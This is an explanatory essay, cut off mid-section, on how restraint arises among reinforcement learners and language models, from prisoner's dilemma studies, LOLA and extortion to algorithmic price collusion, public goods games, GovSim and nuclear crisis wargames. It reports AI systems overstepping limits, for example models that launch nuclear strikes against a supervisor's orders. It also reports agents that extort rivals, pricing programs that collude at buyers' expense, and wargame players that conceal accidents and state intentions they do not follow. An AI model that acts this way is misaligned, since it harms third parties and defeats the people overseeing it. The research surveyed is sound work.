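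Cooperation requires more patience when retaliation is milder. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 in both rounds. The immediate gain of 2 outweighs the loss of 3 in the next round unless γ is at least 2/3.

The calculation also holds only if the end of the game is uncertain or distant. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Retaliation then can't deter defection in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

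Cooperation of this kind is deterred restraint, so it would end if the rival lost the ability to retaliate.

### The folk theorem

Cooperation is possible above the threshold, but so are many other outcomes. Under the folk theorem, very patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play in equilibrium, as long as each gets more on average than it could guarantee by itself. In this game the guaranteed amount is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

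For example, one player might defect in every second round while the other always cooperates. The first player then averages 4 per round and the second 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, the second player does better to accept the bad deal, provided γ is at least about 0.85.

Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a player who cooperates against a rival that always defects gets 0 instead of 1. Whether two learners end up at peace therefore depends on where they start and how they learn.

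### Why independent learners drift into conflict

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of simple learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 0 and its victim −3. As before, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, and they set it to 0.96. Over 50 training runs, the learners still averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant mutual defection.

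Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Each learner repeatedly adjusted its own probabilities in the direction that raised its own reward, treating the other's policy as fixed. This leads to defection in a few steps:

1. At the start, neither player's moves depend much on what the other did last. Retaliation is therefore weak or absent.
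2. With these scores, cooperating always loses a player 1 point in the current round. If the rival doesn't respond, nothing makes up for the loss later.
3. Both learners therefore cooperate less, whatever happened in the previous round.
4. Each learner's reward falls as the other defects more. But each treats the change as something that happened in its surroundings, and has no way to connect it with its own behaviour.
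5. Once both almost always defect, a learner that cooperates slightly more only loses by it, so the learning stops there.

The two learners reach one of the worst equilibria by improving their own rewards one step at a time, even though neither makes an error at any step.

### Fruit, wolves and shared orchards

Most real restraint takes a series of actions, rather than the single action needed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two small video games in which learners had to work out both whether and how to cooperate or attack.

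In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but a player who removes its rival has all the apples to itself. Leibo and colleagues trained independent learners for 40 million steps and counted how often they fired. The learners became aggressive when apples were scarce and when a removed player stayed out for longer. When apples were very plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

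Longer removals in Gathering seem to increase fighting, whereas more serious injuries reduce it in Hawk-Dove, where the attacker also risks being injured. Players in Gathering can be hit too, but a longer removal gives whoever fires first more time alone with the apples.

More patient learners were also more aggressive. This doesn't contradict the formula for γ, because the formula assumes a rival that retaliates reliably. In Gathering, firing wastes time now and brings extra apples later, so a learner that gives more weight to the future has more reason to fire. Patience supports restraint only if later punishment outweighs the gains from attacking.

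In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and both earn more if they are close together at the capture. Larger neural networks made learners more cooperative in Wolfpack but more aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. Hunting together in Wolfpack requires coordination, whereas in Gathering it takes skill to aim at a moving rival and very little to pick apples without attacking. A more capable learner may therefore be better at whichever behaviour is more complicated, whether or not it is peaceful.

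*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies restraint in harvesting a shared supply of apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area that loses all its apples never recovers during that game. A single learner on a small map found a sustainable way to harvest. In a group, the apples one player leaves mostly go to others.

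Group training went through three phases. For about 900 games, the players wandered, ate whatever they found and learned not to use their beams, which removed a player for 25 steps. They then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the orchard in every game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about the 1,500th game, harvests recovered until they slightly exceeded the original level.

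The apples recovered because the players learned to fire a beam at each other, not because they decided to take less. The firing kept some players out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players used up the apples much sooner. In another experiment, only one of 12 players could fire. It drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while the others ruined most of the rest.

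The players had become more aggressive, and the orchard survived because fewer of them were harvesting at any one time. Its health alone was therefore not evidence that the group had learned restraint. On maps where walls made a territory easy to defend, the results were also much less equal. Researchers still use games of this kind as tests, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a faster set of them.

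### Learning with the rival's learning in mind

Foerster and colleagues tried to stop the drift into defection by changing how each learner adjusts its policy. Their method, LOLA, has each learner ask what its reward will be after the rival has made its own next adjustment. Suppose each policy is a single number, θ₁ for the player and θ₂ for the rival, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in proportion to

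∂V₁/∂θ₁

which is how much its own reward would rise if only θ₁ changed. LOLA predicts that the rival will change θ₂ by η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the rival's step, and uses

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The last factor measures how changing the player's policy alters the direction in which the rival learns. The factor before it measures how much the player gains when the rival's policy moves in that direction.

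In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. Let k be how much more often the player cooperates after the rival has cooperated than after it has defected. If the rival cooperates now, it loses 1 point and can expect 2k more in the next round, worth 2γk after discounting. At γ = 0.96, the rival gains by cooperating when k is above about 0.52, so a rival that learns from reward will learn to cooperate.

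An ordinary learner has no reason to increase k, because it ignores how k affects the rival's learning. The extra term in LOLA accounts for this effect and pushes the player to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which is roughly tit-for-tat.

Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and their play was consistent with tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of cases. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, the LOLA learner did better, averaging −1.28 against the ordinary learner's −1.54.

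Foerster and colleagues then tried a game with red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, or about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the rival's policy from its moves instead of reading it directly.

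Few real rivals would let anyone read their policies. LOLA also assumes that the rival is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both sides use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each side expects to shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return.

### Extortion that turns into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need to read the rival's policy. Their agents remember a long series of games, during which the rival keeps updating its policy. Training credits a move with rewards from later games as well as the current one. An agent can therefore discover by trial and error that some moves make the rival learn to cooperate.

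When such an agent trained against ordinary learners, it learned to extort them. Meulemans and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues but added 2 to every score, so each player gets 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. If an extorter cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its rival cooperates and never after its rival defects, a patient rival does best by always cooperating. The rival shows this restraint only because the extorter has made every alternative worse, and it averages 0.2 while the extorter averages 1.4.

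Two extorters can't both get 1.4. Each offers the other some reward for cooperating, so both learn to cooperate more, and in the experiments they ended up cooperating fully. Meulemans and colleagues found that a mixed group of ordinary and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, even if the learning-aware agents started by always defecting. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because they had no simpler rivals from which to discover that a rival's learning can be influenced.

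They explain LOLA with the same idea. If LOLA looks only a few of the rival's learning steps ahead, it tries to shape the rival while also taking account of how the rival currently plays, which leads to cooperation. If it looks many steps ahead, both sides try to extort each other and do badly.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without any special method for shaping a rival. The agents play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and can see the full history of the current game. They face another learner in half their games and a fixed strategy, set by five randomly chosen probabilities, in the other half. They are not told which kind of opponent they have.

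With this mixture of opponents, even a standard learning method led to cooperation. Weis and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find out why. An agent trained against random strategies learns to work out how its opponent plays and adjust within a single game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learns to exploit this adjustment to extort it. When two extorters train against each other, they move towards cooperation, as in the earlier work.

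Two small changes to the training brought back mutual defection. One was to leave out the random strategies. The other was to tell each agent at the start who its opponent was, so it no longer had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

All these versions used the same reward, and none added concern for the other player. So training on reward alone can produce restraint through deterrence between learners, but whether it does can depend on the opponents they train against. Training the same agents only against each other would have produced constant conflict.

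The evidence comes from one simple game with two actions. Each match lasted exactly 100 rounds, so perfect reasoners would defect from the start. Weis and colleagues say their small networks treat 100 rounds much like an endless game. A more capable agent might learn to defect near the end, and its rivals might then learn to defect earlier. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to larger models, but they haven't shown that it does.

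### Programs that learned not to cut prices

Sellers who compete on price face a similar dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to avoid undercutting each other.

In the main experiment, two programs sell similar products and choose one of 15 prices in each period. Each program sees only the two prices from the previous period and receives its own profit as the reward. It keeps a table of 3,375 value estimates, one for each combination of the two past prices and a possible new price. It chooses prices at random at first and gradually explores less during training. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to collude.

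Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0, what competing firms would earn, to 1, what a single monopolist would earn. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. They averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs with the settings the researchers examined most closely.

The programs could be keeping prices high because they deter each other, or only because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. To find out which, the researchers waited until a pair's behaviour had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price too. After a short price war, both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the price cut lowered the total profit of the program that cut first, by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

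The programs learned from reward to forgive as well as punish, and none learned to retaliate permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploring programs will sooner or later cut a price by accident, and permanent retaliation would then leave both stuck with low profits.

The behaviour largely disappeared when the researchers removed the conditions for retaliation. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than competing firms would. When the researchers lowered the weight on the next period to 0.35, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.16. About 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could come from the limited choice of prices.

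These programs were independent learners, like the ones that drifted into defection in the prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason for the different result is that they explored so much. With the settings used for the price-cut test, each program tried every price about 20 times after every pair of past prices through random exploration alone, so it had many chances to learn how its rival responded. Foerster's ordinary learners only made small adjustments to their current behaviour. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

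Economists disagree about how much the result says about real markets. Collusion survived several changes to the simulation, though it often became weaker:

| Change to the market | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (two firms) | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The strongest reason for doubt is how long the learning takes. At mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than a year and a half at one price change a minute and over 2,300 years at one a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices begin to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulator first, although the simulator would have to include rivals that respond realistically.

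Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm. In an article for Competition Policy International, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This pattern fits collusion, but the researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices, and couldn't see what the software had learned.

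Whoever is right about real markets, the experiment shows that restraint between rivals can harm other people. In the simulated market, the margin over cost is about 47 per cent under competition and about twice as large under full collusion, and buyers pay the difference. Similarly, two armed states that deter each other might agree to divide a weaker neighbour. A designer who rewards programs for avoiding conflict with each other also has to check whether their restraint harms anyone else.

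### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

All this restraint depends on future meetings, but the philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested agent can have reason to hold back even when it will never meet the other side again. He argued that the agent should become a "constrained maximiser", which keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with anyone it expects to do the same, even when it would gain by breaking them. With everyone else, it does what is best for itself. A "straightforward maximiser" always does what is best for itself.

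Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to tell constrained maximisers from straightforward ones. If everyone could see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and get 3 each in the first prisoner's dilemma above. Nobody would cooperate with straightforward maximisers, who would get 1. If nobody could see anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

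He worked out how good the judgement has to be. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser passes for one of them and exploits its partner. In all other meetings, both sides defect and get 1. The averages are then:

- constrained: 1 + ½ × 2p − ½ × q = 1 + p − q/2
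- straightforward: 1 + ½ × 4q = 1 + 2q

The constrained maximiser does better if p is more than 2.5 times q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, it averages 1.7, while the straightforward maximiser averages 1.4. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than 6.5 times q, so constraint is much harder to establish where it is rare.

The main objection is that an agent gains more by pretending to be a constrained maximiser than by being one. It would get the same offers of cooperation but could break its word whenever that benefited it, so it should avoid the losses that come from keeping bad bargains.

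Gauthier replies that faking isn't reliable enough among translucent people, because someone who intends to cheat will sometimes give themselves away and lose the benefits of cooperation. He adds that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at detecting cheats, since their own disposition benefits them only if they can. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how easily people can detect cheats, which could change. Cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding, and Gauthier's calculation doesn't show who will win.

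His argument implies that if rivals can see what a system that learns from reward would do, as well as what it does, they may make better offers from the start to one whose policy is never to break an agreement. That policy may then earn more in total than one that would break agreements. The case against unconditional restraint is that a policy which passes up a profitable attack can't be the best one, but this assumes that rivals respond only to what the player does.

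The system would have to learn during training that breaking agreements can lose it later deals. Suppose a small change to the policy makes the system slightly more likely to break an agreement after the other side has done its part. If the other side can't detect the change, the system's reward goes up and training reinforces the change. The system would learn to keep agreements only if its partners noticed such changes quickly enough to refuse the next deal.

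Telling agents something about their opponents isn't enough. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, agents that knew their opponent was another learner ended up defecting, but they weren't told whether that learner would cooperate. Gauthier's argument depends on partners who can recognise an agent's disposition to keep its word and can't easily be fooled by an agent that has learned to imitate it.

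## Whether more calculation makes language models hold back

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of human writing, which includes peace treaties, revenge stories and textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma. People then rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Developers also reward many models for completing tasks, such as solving maths problems with checkable answers. A language model's restraint may come from any of these stages, so it cannot be attributed to reward alone.

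Comparing language models can still show what extra calculation does, because some, called reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering and others don't. WOPR gives up war after thinking it through. If such thinking generally leads to restraint, reasoning models should hold back more than ordinary ones.

### A game in which good arithmetic pays badly

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Each of four players gets 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared project. The project doubles all contributions and divides the total equally, so a contribution of 100 becomes 200 and returns 50 to each player.

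| Other players who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 50 more by contributing nothing. But if all four reason this way they end up with 100 each, when they could have had 200. (Keeping the points isn't an attack, so the game tests restraint only loosely. It does test whether a player will pass up a gain that leaves the others worse off.)

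Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, play this game 100 times in each of several conditions. When it answered directly, it contributed 96 per cent of the time. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed 33 per cent of the time, and five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut its contributions by more than half.

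However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not neutral. In the example that Li and Shirado give, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", and a model that follows this advice will keep its points.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies. The table gives the number of contributions in 100 trials.

| Models | Ordinary | Reasoning |
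|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Contributions fell by only six. The other companies' rows each compare two models that may differ in training as well as in how much they reason. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without extended reasoning.

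In another game, one player takes points from a second, and the model can spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. So o1 held back from a hostile act as well as a generous one. Its restraint may not help a group, though, because a player who expects no punishment has less reason to behave well. In the DeepSeek and Claude models, reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment.

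Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game with seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people had in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

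Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation, but in their results o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The evidence for this rise is weak because the high setting had only one run, in which most agents contributed a lot and nearly a third contributed very little. Average payoffs also fell as effort increased, probably because the agents used more punishments relative to rewards. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

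### When the game continues

A model that keeps its points in a single round may have answered the question correctly as posed. Li and Shirado's instructions set no goal, and a reader can reasonably assume that the aim of a "game" with points is to collect them. Repeated play better tests whether calculation leads to restraint, because players can retaliate in later rounds, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

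Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These figures seem to count what a whole group gained by contributing, which can be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o contributed less and less over time. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the models in advance that there would be more rounds, so a model could have taken any round for the last. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models reason about the future.

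In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the language models how likely each match was to continue, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from them, each with a written reason. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models. The tournaments had five phases, and strategies that scored above average tended to have more copies in the next phase.

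Under the formula for permanent retaliation, the threshold for cooperation here is a 50 per cent chance of another round. A model that calculates well should therefore cooperate when the match has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, and defect when that chance is 75 per cent.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
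| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini did roughly what the formula recommends. Its restraint seems to have come from deterrence, since it disappeared when retaliation became unlikely. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and it had died out by the third phase of that tournament. The survivors were 16 copies of Gemini and eight of a strategy that starts by defecting and then copies its rival. Players like these nearly always defect against each other, so they earn about a third of what cooperators would.

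Judging by its written reasons, Gemini's calculations affected its choices. In a sample from the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, almost all of Gemini's reasons mentioned how long the match might last, compared with three of ten from GPT-4o mini. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated, it did so because it had miscalculated the average length of the match as four rounds instead of about 1.3.

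Payne and Alloui-Cros cite cases like this to argue that the model reaches its decision through its written reasoning. That is plausible, but they ran each condition only once, on small models that are now old, and did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

### Newer models

Newer models seem better at recognising when cooperation benefits them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), De Melo, Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents. A generous opponent always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate, but never let it come out ahead. The models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous opponents and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Three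 older models without extended reasoning had cooperated in only 74.4 per cent of rounds with the generous opponents.

The reasoning models cooperated more when their partner made it worthwhile. A control game, the harmony game, suggests that this was partly because they made fewer mistakes. In this game, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always did.

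Extended reasoning may not be the cause, because the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. When de Melo and colleagues reduced how much the newer models could reason, they still did better than the older models in the harmony game.

In the last round nobody can retaliate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points instead of 5. Against generous opponents, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation, but not if it had a bad one. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have cooperated in earlier rounds to avoid retaliation. Claude kept cooperating even when defecting would have earned it more points, but only with partners who had treated it well.

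*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between companies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's four leading models were within 2.5 percentage points of each other. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. In purely competitive games, however, all the models played close to the strategies recommended in game theory.

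Other recent experiments give less reason for optimism about reasoning:

- In *CoopEval* (2026), GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of a public goods game even when the game was going to continue. Contracts helped, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate.
- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that withheld help from each other even though giving it cost them nothing. The private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". It was bargaining in a task that gave it nothing to bargain for.

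Having models answer without explicit reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation either. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered this way and cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round, but 25 per cent when it could see 80. Its behaviour also varied a lot between runs when the histories were longer.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether the language models of the time could share a resource without destroying it, the same problem the learners faced in the apple orchard. In one version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are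 left, the stock collapses for good.

If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty it in the first month, they average 20 tons each and get nothing more. But a single agent can still gain by overfishing. If one takes 20 tons while the others take 10, the 40 tons left double to 80. To get the lake back to 100, the group can catch only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. After two months, the overfisher has caught 6 tons more than it would have at 10 tons a month, and each of the others has caught 4 tons less.

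Piatti and colleagues ran this version and two equivalent ones, about grazing land and pollution. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the other models never sustained it that long. When the more successful models couldn't talk to each other, they overused the resource by 22 per cent more.

Here, the models that calculated better also showed more restraint. Models that scored higher on a separate test of choosing a sustainable catch also kept the resource going longer, and those scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time. This is only a correlation, and the higher-scoring models may have had other advantages, such as being more persuasive in the discussions.

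The researchers then tried a form of moral reasoning called universalisation, which means asking "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer.

That large improvement may not come from moral reasoning, because the added sentence also stated the size of the largest sustainable catch, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out. Researchers could find out which part helped by giving the number and the moral question to separate groups of agents.

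### Rewarding moral choices

A developer can also change what a model gains from cooperating. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a language model, or trained an existing model further, by having it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward depends on an action's consequences, and a deontological reward on whether the action follows a moral rule.

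A utilitarian reward could add up both players' points. With the usual scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. The model always does better by cooperating, so there is no longer a dilemma, and better calculation would make it cooperate more reliably. A deontological reward might keep the model's own points but subtract 3 for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. If that partner cooperates again, defecting is worth 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating. Both rewards include concern for the other player, so a model trained on them would not be learning restraint from its own points alone.

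Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games with simple payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned anything general. The objection is reasonable, because a model could do well in all of these games by learning to pick the cooperative option from a small table, yet still overfish a lake or start a fight when the choice was presented differently.

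*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar attempt that used examples instead of rewards. A fairly small set of examples substantially changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but its choices sometimes didn't fit its stated beliefs about what the other player would do.

Moral training can also make a model easier to exploit, as *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes, citing earlier studies. With the utilitarian reward in the example, a model would keep cooperating with a rival that always defects, so the rival would score 5 points in every round and the model would score 0. The deontological reward avoids this because it doesn't penalize the model for defecting once the rival has defected.

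## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested language models in wargames, in which a model leads a country or advises its leader. A wargame offers many more ways to hold back than a prisoner's dilemma. A player can protest, freeze trade, give up ground or surrender. It can also escalate the conflict, in several of these games up to nuclear war.

### Early wargames

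In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. The models were early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama-2 Chat, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated to a statistically significant degree early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) adds that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

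Computers may have made wargames more likely to escalate even before language models arrived. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, on Rivera's work cites a 2021 finding that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how language models and national-security experts responded to a crisis scenario between the United States and China, without nuclear options. In Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Payne (2026) goes further in *AI Arms and Influence*, calling the models significantly more aggressive. The comparison is valuable because neither Payne's simulation nor Jensen and colleagues' benchmark includes human players, so their results show how models differ from each other but not whether people would have done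 better.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### How Payne's simulation works

Kenneth Payne, who had earlier run the prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Alloui-Cros, built a much longer crisis game. Two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has the better nuclear forces, and State Beta has the larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

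A turn has four steps:

1. Each player assesses the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the rival's next action.
3. It announces what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will actually do. The two need not match.
4. Both actions take effect at once. The side that escalated further gains territory, and the bigger the gap, the more it gains.

Neither player sees the other's announcement or action until the turn is over. The players choose from 30 options, which Payne describes in words. He also gives each option a number, which the players never see. These are some of them:

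| Payne's number | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Major conventional operations |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Movement of tactical nuclear weapons towards the front |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of worse |
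| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while a strategic war in this game means attacking the rival's capital and population.

Payne also added accidents. When a player chooses an option numbered 125 or higher, the program has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only that player is told that it was an accident. Accidents can therefore only push a game toward escalation. They happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne invited the players to tell their rivals about accidents, but none of them did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

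A player won by knockout if it got five points ahead on territory. Nine of the games had no deadline in the story and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Payne writes that 86 per cent of games ended in a knockout, but his table of game lengths lists knockouts in eight of the nine open-ended games and 11 of the 12 with deadlines, which is 19 of 21, or 90 per cent.

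### What the models chose

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. At least one side threatened a strategic strike in 76 per cent of games.

Some of this may have been accidental, because Payne's counts include moves that an accident had raised. A player who chose only to move tactical weapons forward could end up using one, since a tactical strike is three rungs higher. Accidents certainly matter at the top of the ladder. The counts show three strategic nuclear wars, two by GPT-5.2 and one by Gemini. Gemini chose its war on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose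 strategic war, but he explains in the main text that it did not.)

The figure of 95 per cent also counts whole games, which makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. The two players made about 31 choices in total in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include one. Nuclear use was fairly rare from turn to turn. Out of more than 600 choices, Payne counts 28 turns on which a player chose a tactical strike or something higher and the game continued. This count leaves out final turns, when some of the most extreme attacks took place.

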